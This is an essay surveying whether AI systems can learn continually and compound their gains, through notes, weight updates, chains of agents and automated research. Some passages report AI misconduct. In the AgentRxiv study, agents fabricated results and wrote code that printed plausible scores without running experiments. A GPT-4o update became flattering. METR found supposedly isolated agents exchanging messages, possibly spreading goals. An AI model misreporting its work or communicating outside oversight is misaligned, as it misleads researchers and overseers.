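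Notes in persistent memory last as long as someone keeps the files, and disk space is cheap. But an agent can use only what it wrote down and can find again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code summarise a long session to make room in the context window. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. If each summary keeps 90% of the useful details in the previous one, about 35% remain after ten summaries. An agent that keeps its original notes can avoid some of this loss.

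Patel also doubts that notes can teach a skill. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions. He argues that no student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Whatever training stores in a model's weights is available in every session without a search. Training also compresses what it stores. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its weights have room for only 0.075 bits per token. Patel calculates that the context window uses 320 kilobytes per token, which is 35 million times as much. This ratio compares memory use, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token can carry at most 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes must be working data that the model computes from the text. But Patel is probably right that compression helps, since people get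 better at a job by keeping a few lessons from each week, and a perfect transcript would not do the same for them.

### Agents that learn from their notes

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Zora Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent can improve by keeping notes while its weights stay fixed. The agent, built on GPT-4, worked through tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. After each task, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If it had, the system extracted a general routine and added it to the agent's instructions. The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for a similar agent without this memory.

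Some routines built on earlier ones. Once the agent had a routine for finding a place by name, it could use that as the first step in looking up the place's postcode. On the map tasks, though, the success rate rose over about the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. A website has a limited number of useful routines, much as the pigeons had only one shortest route.

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs to control the character, and the system saved the ones that worked so that later programs could call them. A version without this library levelled off in the later stages, while the full system kept discovering new items. A test for compounding needs this kind of comparison, and the result suggests that accumulation helped. But the run lasted only 160 rounds, and Minecraft's tools progress in a fixed order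 from wood to diamond, which GPT-4 had surely read about. The library helped the agent use what GPT-4 already knew, which is a smaller achievement than producing new knowledge.

### How new training erases old knowledge

Adding a note about a new client leaves the notes about old clients intact, but changing a network's weights to teach it something new can make it suddenly lose much of what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned sums involving the number one and then sums involving two. The network quickly lost the first set as it learned the second.

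A network with two weights can show why learning a new answer can erase an old one. The network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. If both weights are 1, inputs of 1 and 1 correctly give 2. The network is then trained to give 3 for inputs of 1 and 0. The second weight has no effect on this example, so training raises only the first, from 1 to 3. Inputs of 1 and 1 now give 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, but training on the new example alone did not penalise the network for losing the old answer.

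Training on old and new examples together would have found those weights, and developers mix old data into new training for this reason. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says updating a model means retraining it on everything. One reader objected that developers can continue training an existing model on new material and a sample of the old, which costs much less.

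Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA add-on can describe a change to the whole table using two thin tables with 65,536 numbers in all, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares such add-ons to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes, though no reasonable number would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

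Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. With standard training, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the least useful units to random values.

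Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. But those image experiments measured how well networks learned new tasks, so they are weak evidence that the method preserves old ones. A large language model also has far more to preserve than those networks did.

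### Can fixed weights stand in for years of learning?

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that notes and longer context windows could never replace changes to the weights. He distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways of understanding the world. In his view, no system of notes could make a 15-year-old equal to the expert they would become after 20 years in a field, and no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, into GPT-5. His examples of real continual learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, which started from random weights and became an expert by playing itself.

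He then asks whether a model could acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a game-playing agent learns the Atari game Breakout over a million updates to its weights, while a second network, of the kind used in language models, learns to predict the agent's moves. The developer then freezes the second network. To keep imitating the agent as it improves, the frozen network would have to reproduce, with its own weights fixed, a different network whose weights change at every step.

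An ideal imitator that could search all possible computer programs would eventually find the agent's learning algorithm, but a real network can only find the closest match that its design can express. Byrnes thinks the same limit applies to imitating people. In his view, a language model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

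Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If someone sealed such a country off for 100 years, Byrnes would expect it to develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe language models with fixed weights could do this, however long their context windows. He asks whether a model could understand, criticise and extend a wholly unfamiliar science from a giant textbook in its context window, and answers "absolutely not".

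Models can learn new skills from material in their context window. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same grammar and other materials. But the model already knew many other human languages, and it would have less related knowledge to draw on when learning an unfamiliar science.

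There is also some direct evidence against his claim about imitation. Michael Laskin and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the recorded learning histories of game-playing agents. With its weights frozen, the network then improved at new tasks by trial and error within its context window. The tasks were small, however, and Byrnes thought the three papers of this type he had read oversold results that didn't really work. Even if the results hold, they show much less learning than a million updates would involve.

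One reader objected to Byrnes's post by proposing an agent that writes new facts to a database and looks them up later. The reader asked why it wouldn't count as learning if the agent could fill the database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks that no one has written yet. Byrnes answered that this was not what he meant by real continual learning, and that he didn't mind what anyone else called it. His reply doesn't settle what such an agent could do. An agent that used those textbooks well would be very capable, so his case depends on the claim that a model can't use them well until their concepts are in its weights.

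Another reader suggested letting a model learn something in its context window, training it on the results, and repeating. Byrnes agreed that this would be continual learning, because the weights would change, but said it would no longer be imitation. He doubted that a model could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights this way, but said it remained to be seen.

A third reader argued that the dispute wasn't about continual learning. If learning from experience gave a model real understanding, a copy frozen at that point would have it too. So to claim that no frozen model ever understands anything is to doubt that these systems can learn properly.

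Byrnes makes a good case that a single frozen model can't do the work of decades, but his sealed country excludes the new models that developers train every few months, on data that increasingly includes the work of earlier ones. A series of frozen models could in principle accumulate knowledge as human generations do, though more slowly than a loop in which every session changed the weights.

### Experiments that write to the weights

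In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues describe SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and trains on them. The researchers then ask it questions about the passage without showing it again. They use reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kinds of statement that lead to better answers.

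A model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after two rounds of SEAL. Training on study material from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. SEAL had made the model better at preparing study material, and this skill carried over to new passages. But as the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones and answered fewer questions about them correctly.

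Patel favours a method called on-policy self-distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. Only the teacher has everything from a long session in its context window. The student attempts a task, and training moves its output at each step towards the token the teacher would have chosen. The method needs no verifier and changes the weights only a little.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), using a teacher that is given a worked example. A single model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, which is real progress against forgetting. But the training only moves the student towards what the teacher can already do with the material in its context window. If Byrnes is right that models can't handle a web of unfamiliar concepts in that window, the student would have little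 to learn from the teacher.

Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) uses a second network to turn a document directly into a LoRA add-on, approximating the result of training without running a separate training process for each document. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a long text, it was almost perfect even when the text was more than four times as long as the main model's context window. A reader cited this work to Byrnes as evidence that language models have no inherent disadvantage in continual learning. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they did not qualify. The test fits his distinction well, since a hidden fact is information.

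Google researchers have instead changed the network's design. Titans, published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that adjusts its own weights during use when the incoming text is surprising. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, goes further by dividing weights into groups that update at different speeds. The fast groups take in new material, while the slow ones retain what the model learned earlier.

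*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models had to learn two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model, learning in its context window, lost Manchu after it was taught Kalamang. A modified Llama model that updated at three speeds performed nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

The largest model that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch using their own design had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny compared with commercial systems. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The method still relies on people to supply neatly prepared data. The researchers didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings, and Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough.

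Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to teach existing models about events the models could not have read about. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, a typhoon and a Brazilian World Cup win. Their system, Synapse, uses another language model to turn the events into news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 53.73% with an alternative method. Synapse's advantage was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a wind speed, and a database search did better on those. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse as a system that updates continuously.

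In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains that the model received its own weights, practice math problems and a programming workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions under the second of two protocols, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by a negligible 0.5. If the withdrawals count as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points.

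Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made edits that broke them. To test for a loop, the researchers would have to start each session from the model edited in the previous one and check whether the gains grew or ran out.

In a related experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably brought out ability that the model already had, as random rewards did for the Qwen model. The editor was also far more capable than the model it edited, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a model can do for itself.

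The memory experiments come closest to showing that earlier gains can produce later ones, because some of the saved routines contained earlier routines. The weight experiments mostly show that a model can learn new material or retain old material. None shows that each round of learning makes the next more productive.

### What products remember

By early 2026, memory features were standard in ChatGPT and Claude. They summarise past conversations into a profile and add it to the context window at the start of a new conversation. Coding agents read project instruction files at the start of each session and can load guides to particular tasks when needed. These profiles, instructions and guides are all persistent memory in text form.

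*Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after July 2026, describes continual learning in current agents as "entirely explicit", meaning that it happens through text files and the software around the model. According to the essay, Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant details, such as the user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

The weights behind these products still don't change during use. OpenAI and Anthropic do train later models on some consumers' conversations unless the users opt out. That can improve the next model for everyone, but it won't make the current one remember how a particular company files its invoices.

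Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and learns from which suggestions people accept. In September 2025, Cursor said it could release an updated model and collect new data for the next update within two hours. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Patel points out that every user helps to teach this model the same narrow task. As of June 2026, he knew of no product whose weights were updated differently for different users.

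Cost is part of the reason. A developer can serve many people at once from a single set of weights, and would lose much of that efficiency if each customer had a separate set. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large businesses might pay for their own set anyway, because a company that spends over $200,000 a year on a senior engineer could afford a model that had learned all its code and documents.

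### A prediction for 2026

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any office job. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later that it was a major obstacle. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports.

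Others thought the argument mattered less than it seemed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. Mowshowitz thought language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

With a month of the year left, the public evidence was against Douglas. No known product learned a job over six months the way a new employee would. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said on 24 November that models lacked basic learning capabilities. He said GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't be his video editor. The experiments with weights were still small, and some had no independent replication. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", though, so he could perhaps count good notes and long context windows. Companies may also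 have unpublished methods.

The year supports Mowshowitz's point, because AI systems produced research mathematics and broke into other organisations' computers although continual learning remained unsolved. Patel had also changed his view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build it. He now expected superintelligence by 2030, because AI research has many measurable goals and so suits the present kind of training. On that view, automated research may produce the missing ability.

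### Is there a continual learning overhang?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context window, with no path between them. Building that path might quickly increase models' abilities if no other major obstacle appeared, and it might also weaken safety methods that assume fixed weights. The argument is similar to Thane's from 2023, but by 2026 several partly working methods existed.

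Patel adds that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their compute to run models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He thinks this work also produces the most valuable evidence, such as what people want and which mistakes a model makes in real organisations. Measured by compute alone, this overhang is still tiny compared with the one Pope described, so it could be large only if models can learn things from real work that no training exercise teaches.

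That seems plausible for skills such as running a business, where nobody can replay the same year a thousand times. But a way to move lessons from the context window into the weights would not necessarily deliver all the gains at once, because someone still has to select what is worth learning. Patel imagines a user in 2027 who works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up, after which the model absorbs the week's lessons. A thumbs up is a weak verifier, though. In April 2025, OpenAI added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that the signal may have contributed.

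Patel also describes a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something like this, playing dozens of imagined games for each real step. It could probably beat a novice human after each had played two hours of an unfamiliar Atari game. Atari games are much easier to simulate than a company, though, and practice in a bad simulation would teach the wrong lessons.

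### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel expected a sudden effect mainly because AI systems can combine what their copies learn. A thousand human accountants each spend years gaining experience, and most of it stays with them. If a thousand copies of an AI could merge their experience into one set of weights, every copy would have all of it. With copies in every occupation, one system would be learning every job at once. In 2025, Patel thought such an AI might in effect become superintelligent quite quickly, without a better algorithm.

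Having many copies could also make up for slow learning. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested that a group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies, the group would learn ten times as fast as one person. This works only where many copies can do similar work. The commenter gave war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

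By December 2025, Patel himself expected diminishing returns from adding more copies. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others had missed. If a useful lesson comes up in one consulting job out of 1,000, and each copy does one job, the first 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of finding it. The next 1,000 add only 23 percentage points. Further copies keep finding rarer lessons, which are useful less often.

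He also expected developers to release poor early versions first, competitors to copy them, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. If he is right, copies would start pooling what they learn while each one still learned badly, and the benefits of pooling would arrive over years.

Copies could also share only some of what they learn. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and a law firm probably wouldn't want its cases to improve a model that its opponents also use. Much of what an agent learns on the job is private or applies only in one office. A shared model could still learn general skills, such as how to recover when a project goes wrong, if some method could separate them from clients' secrets.

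## Agents that pass what they learn to other agents

Sharing between agents resembles human culture more closely than the other three candidate loops do. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast that language models had no real equivalent of culture.

Patel presented Karpathy with Pope's argument that AI training already passes knowledge on. Karpathy answered "Yes and no" and went on to say that "LLMs don't really have culture right now and it's one of the impediments".

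Karpathy imagined a giant scratchpad that a model edits for itself as it reads and works, or a book that one model writes to inspire or shock other models. He also wanted models to set one another harder and harder problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero had already tried this on a small scale in 2025, but he had seen nothing that convinced him.

He thought the models were still too immature, like savant children who remember everything without really knowing what they are doing. That comparison looks dated now that models prove research theorems, although being good at mathematics doesn't make a model good at teaching. He also wondered whether developers give models so much human knowledge that they have no incentive to create their own. An experiment from the year before gives this second idea some support.

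### Generations of small learners

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small game-playing networks, not language models. The networks had to recall a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route through a set of cities. Each learner earned rewards only for its own performance but could watch the previous generation at work. The chance of seeing its predecessors fell to zero over its lifetime, so by the end it had to do the task alone.

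In one version, every generation started from random weights and inherited only what it could observe. On the digit task, one round of inheritance was enough to beat a lone learner trained for as long as five generations. On the route task it took two generations, and later ones improved less, levelling off as the homing pigeons had.

Cook and colleagues describe this as a comparison at equal total experience, but their formula counts the length of each life and not the number of learners. Each generation had between three and eight members. Five generations of five learners take 25 training runs, while the lone learner had the equivalent of five. The experiment therefore shows that several short lives can beat one long life, but it doesn't show that a population beats one agent given the same total compute.

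The extra compute may not have mattered much, because the lone learner had stuck with what it learned first and stopped improving. Resetting part of its network also helped, and resetting combined with inheritance worked best. So some of the gain probably comes from a fresh start, and the rest from having another agent to watch.

Another version kept the weights frozen, so each learner could adapt only through its memory of the current game. These networks had first learned how to learn from others by practising beside an artificial teacher that knew the answers but sometimes made mistakes. On the digit task, teachers that were too erratic weren't worth copying, but those that were too accurate produced networks that copied too much, explored too little and later accumulated less. This is the effect Karpathy worried about, though recalling digits is very different from learning from the whole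 of human writing.

### Messages passed down a chain

Language models can pass on far more than a route, but the content changes as they retell it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) sent each of 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 retellings. All the agents in a chain used the same model and had the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tested six models and ran five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

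The texts often drifted toward the same end point wherever they started. Rude or hostile language soon disappeared. Some models made the texts shorter on average and others made them longer. This drift was strongest when the instructions gave the models the most freedom.

To estimate where a property such as length would settle, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

value after 50 retellings = *I* + *s* × starting value

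If *s* is between 0 and 1, further chains bring the value closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), the same formula that gave the ceiling in the levelling-off model. In an invented example, *I* is 800 characters and *s* is 0.2, so the end point is 1,000. Texts of 2,000 and 100 characters become texts of 1,200 and 820 after one chain, and 1,040 and 964 after a second. By then, a reader can infer almost nothing from their length about how they began.

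No one selected the better retellings in this experiment, and the agents had no task that a better text would have helped with. The experiment therefore can't show improvements accumulating, but it does show that without selection, agents in a chain gradually replace the text they receive with whatever the model tends to write.

Selection does not guarantee improvement either. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation and payoffs rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperation fell among those built on GPT-4o, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable gain. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the rise might have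 come from newcomers' changes to the strategies, as in the retelling chains, rather than from selection. Ruling that out would require a comparison group without selection, which the 2026 study included in its own design.

### What a short note leaves out

The most informative test so far is Yibo Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026), which uses 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to discover, among other things, that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives, so only the rules are worth remembering. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of lives when it started with no information about the rules, and in 95.8% when given a note of at most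 300 characters stating them.

Liu compared a single agent, which played eight lives and remembered them all, with a chain of eight agents, which played one life each. Each agent in the chain left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight generations, a chain had reached the level that a single agent reached after two and a half to four lives, though the chains' scores were still rising.

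Two further setups helped show where the loss occurred. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, each new agent received a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

| What an agent has from earlier lives | Average score, lives 5 to 8 |
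|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

Changing agents caused no loss, and 300 characters were enough to state all the rules. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Some rules take several lives to work out, and a writer that has seen only one life and an old note doesn't know which observations will matter, so it leaves out ones that its successor can't recover. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to keep a list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

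The contents of the notes did level off. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30% of a world's rules correctly after the first life and 50% after the fifth, and then stayed there. Two of Liu's other measurements roughly predict this. A correctly stated rule survived into the next note 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. At those rates, losses and gains balance when a note contains about 56% of the rules, because 11% of 56 is about the same as 14% of 44. Scores can't keep rising for long once the notes have stopped improving.

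*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model of learners who teach their successors. In the model, a fraction of a bit of communication capacity can determine whether knowledge accumulates or plateaus. In Liu's worlds, however, the writers had enough capacity but could not fill it. This supports Kulveit's objection to Pope that a channel can have enough capacity and still carry little information.

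Liu gave the lone agent and the chain the same number of lives, but the lone agent used more compute because it kept its whole history in view. The worlds are also tiny, and eight lives fit easily into a context window. The result still points to an advantage AI has over human generations. Agents can leave their successors a complete record of what they saw and did, which people can't, and Liu found that a successor with that record did as well as the agent that had lived through it. For long projects, the record will eventually outgrow the context window, so someone will have to decide what to leave out.

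*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents invented new languages and that some of these passed to new agents, including agents that could not construct such a language alone. It concludes that current models already have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution. That seems fair as a claim about foundations, but passing on a finished language meets only part of Mesoudi and Thornton's definition, which also requires successive improvements.

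### A library of papers by agents

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had agents write research papers for one another, several months before Karpathy asked why a model couldn't write a book for other models. Each "laboratory" is a team of agents that reads earlier work, plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes up the result. It then uploads the paper to a shared server that other laboratories can search. Later agents can read the full papers there, so they don't have to rely on summaries of summaries.

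The agents in the first laboratory ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had to find better ways to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 math problems. Before writing each paper, they read five papers by people and five of their own earlier ones. Over 40 papers, the best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%.

Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the run without giving the agents access to their earlier papers. Progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, and the best score was 73.8%. Both versions could test about the same number of ideas, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the gap of 4.4 points, or 22 problems. Luck is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because picking the best of 40 noisy scores inflates the result in both versions. Of the experiments on language models, this one comes closest to showing that inherited results help produce new ones.

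The evidence that a population of laboratories helps is weaker. Three laboratories working at once and sharing their papers reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers and cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. The fair comparison is with several laboratories that work separately. Schmidgall and Moor ran the single laboratory four times, and the best run scored at least 78.2%, so sharing between laboratories added at most 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500.

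Sharing saved time. The three laboratories that shared what they learned passed 76% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But the count appears to be seven papers from each laboratory, or 21 in total, in which case sharing saved hardly any work.

The single laboratory's results were still improving late in its run, so 40 papers are too few to show where they would level off. However, only GPT-4o mini's score improved. The agents that did the research used o3-mini with the same weights throughout. The winning method makes the model reason along several paths and combine the answers, which takes more compute per question. It also raised scores on tests of medical and general knowledge, but on graduate-level science questions the average across five models fell slightly. Schmidgall and Moor judged that even the better discoveries were mostly variations on existing techniques.

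Schmidgall and Moor also did part of the selection themselves, checking programs and outputs by hand before they reported an accuracy. Some of the papers contained results that the agents' code had never produced, and sometimes the agents had written code that printed plausible scores without running the experiment. Agents that relied on such a library without these checks would inherit the invented results too.

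### Peers as verifiers

In *AgentRxiv*, what the agents learned stayed in the papers. POLIS, a system described in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), also trains what its models learn into their weights. Zhuang used four different small models with between 1 and 4 billion weights each. In every round, the models solve newly generated problems, and a solution survives only if all the other models accept it. The models rank the surviving solutions, and POLIS stores the best in a shared memory and trains every model on them. Patel imagined a further kind of pooling, which would merge what copies learn into one set of weights.

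Across four tests of mathematics and science, the models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. The weakest models gained the most, which is consistent with learning from stronger ones, but the strongest model also gained 8.8 points even though the group had no better model for it to copy.

Peer checking mattered most. The four models averaged about 41.5% before they started. Their average rose to 54.8% with the full system but fell to 37.8% without the checks, so sharing unchecked work was worse than not sharing.

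Requiring every peer to agree catches far more errors when the peers' mistakes are independent. If each of three checkers wrongly accepts 20% of bad solutions, all three will accept the same bad solution only 0.8% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure can stay close to 20%. This is probably why Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster than groups of similar models. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model would get less of this benefit.

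The mixed group also plateaued, though at a higher level. POLIS beat the best method without interaction by 2.9 to 6.5 points, but the comparison doesn't report how much compute each method used. With four models, every solution needs three more judgements, which adds substantial compute. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. Zhuang reports a 63% improvement for one model on a 30-problem competition exam, but its score rose from 3.0% to 4.9%, or by about half a problem.

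### Moltbook

Experimenters can remove what agents inherit from other agents and see what changes, but they designed the exchange they study. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, offered a more open setting when it opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that some observers thought Moltbook might be a "liftoff" moment for agents. Meta had bought the site by March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

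The site soon displayed totals of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). By these totals, over a million agents had never written a post, even if no agent had posted twice. Many of the agents also worked elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, and the study compares them to software developers who use the help site Stack Overflow alongside their jobs. A trick that one agent found at work could therefore have spread to thousands of other workplaces.

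The studies offer better evidence of conformity than of growing skill. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Upvotes select some ideas over others, but they reward what other agents like, which may not be what works.

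If agents were building on each other's work, the evidence would look different. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies lasting artefacts in simulated populations of agents, describes lineages that grow more complex over time, rather than disconnected novelties. On Moltbook, a lineage might be a method for some job that successive agents improve, getting better results each time. Counts of posts, votes and replies can't show this, because they don't measure how well the agents do their work.

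Agents built on the same few commercial models will often write alike without having read one another, so similar posts are not good evidence of copying. Researchers can't tell from observation alone whether the similarity comes from copying or from the shared models, because nobody can rerun Moltbook with agents that see none of the earlier posts.

It is also hard to tell how much of the content on Moltbook people wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an AI agent, with no human users. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful. It says that agents "may operate autonomously" and warns about the validity of the data. An owner can tell an agent what to post, and anyone with an agent's access key can probably post in its name. The security company Wiz titled its report on an exposed Moltbook database "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".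 A striking post on the site is therefore weak evidence of what agents do on their own.

Agents have also communicated through channels nobody intended. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents might spread goals this way as well as methods. But we can't tell from the number of messages whether each exchange made the next one more productive.

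## AI doing AI research: the measurements and the growth models

Agents that share notes or papers change what later agents know, but they still run on networks that people designed and trained. AI systems that do AI research could change the weights, the training methods and the network's design, whereas human culture could not make comparable changes to the brain. A model trained by a better method might also be better at finding the next one.

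The drawback is that each generation is slow. An agent can revise a file of notes in seconds, while a company may need months to design, train and test a new leading model. Pope, who named automated research as one of two possible fast loops, expected progress to accelerate sharply around when AI systems contributed more than people did. Developers now publish figures on how close they are to that point, but there is much less evidence on whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

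### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a simple example of the loop. A person gives the system instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. The system picks some of the better programs in its database and has a language model change them. It then scores the new versions, and only the top-ranked correct ones go back into the database, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The system also preserves some variety among the programs it keeps, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

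Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a heavily used routine in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a model had helped to speed up the training of its successors. This feedback loop was very weak. If every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar search to the agents themselves. Each agent is a program that gives a language model instructions and tools for editing and testing code. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own program, and tests the new version on a set of coding problems. It adds the new version to the archive if it still works as a coding agent and otherwise discards it. Mediocre agents stay in the archive because they sometimes have better descendants.

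The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents needed the same skill to improve themselves, so a better agent could in principle make better changes. In support of this, the scores improved less when Zhang and colleagues had a fixed agent make all the modifications.

However, the language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from using an existing model better. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were also fixed. Some later systems relax these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit their own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants have performed.

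### Research without an automatic score

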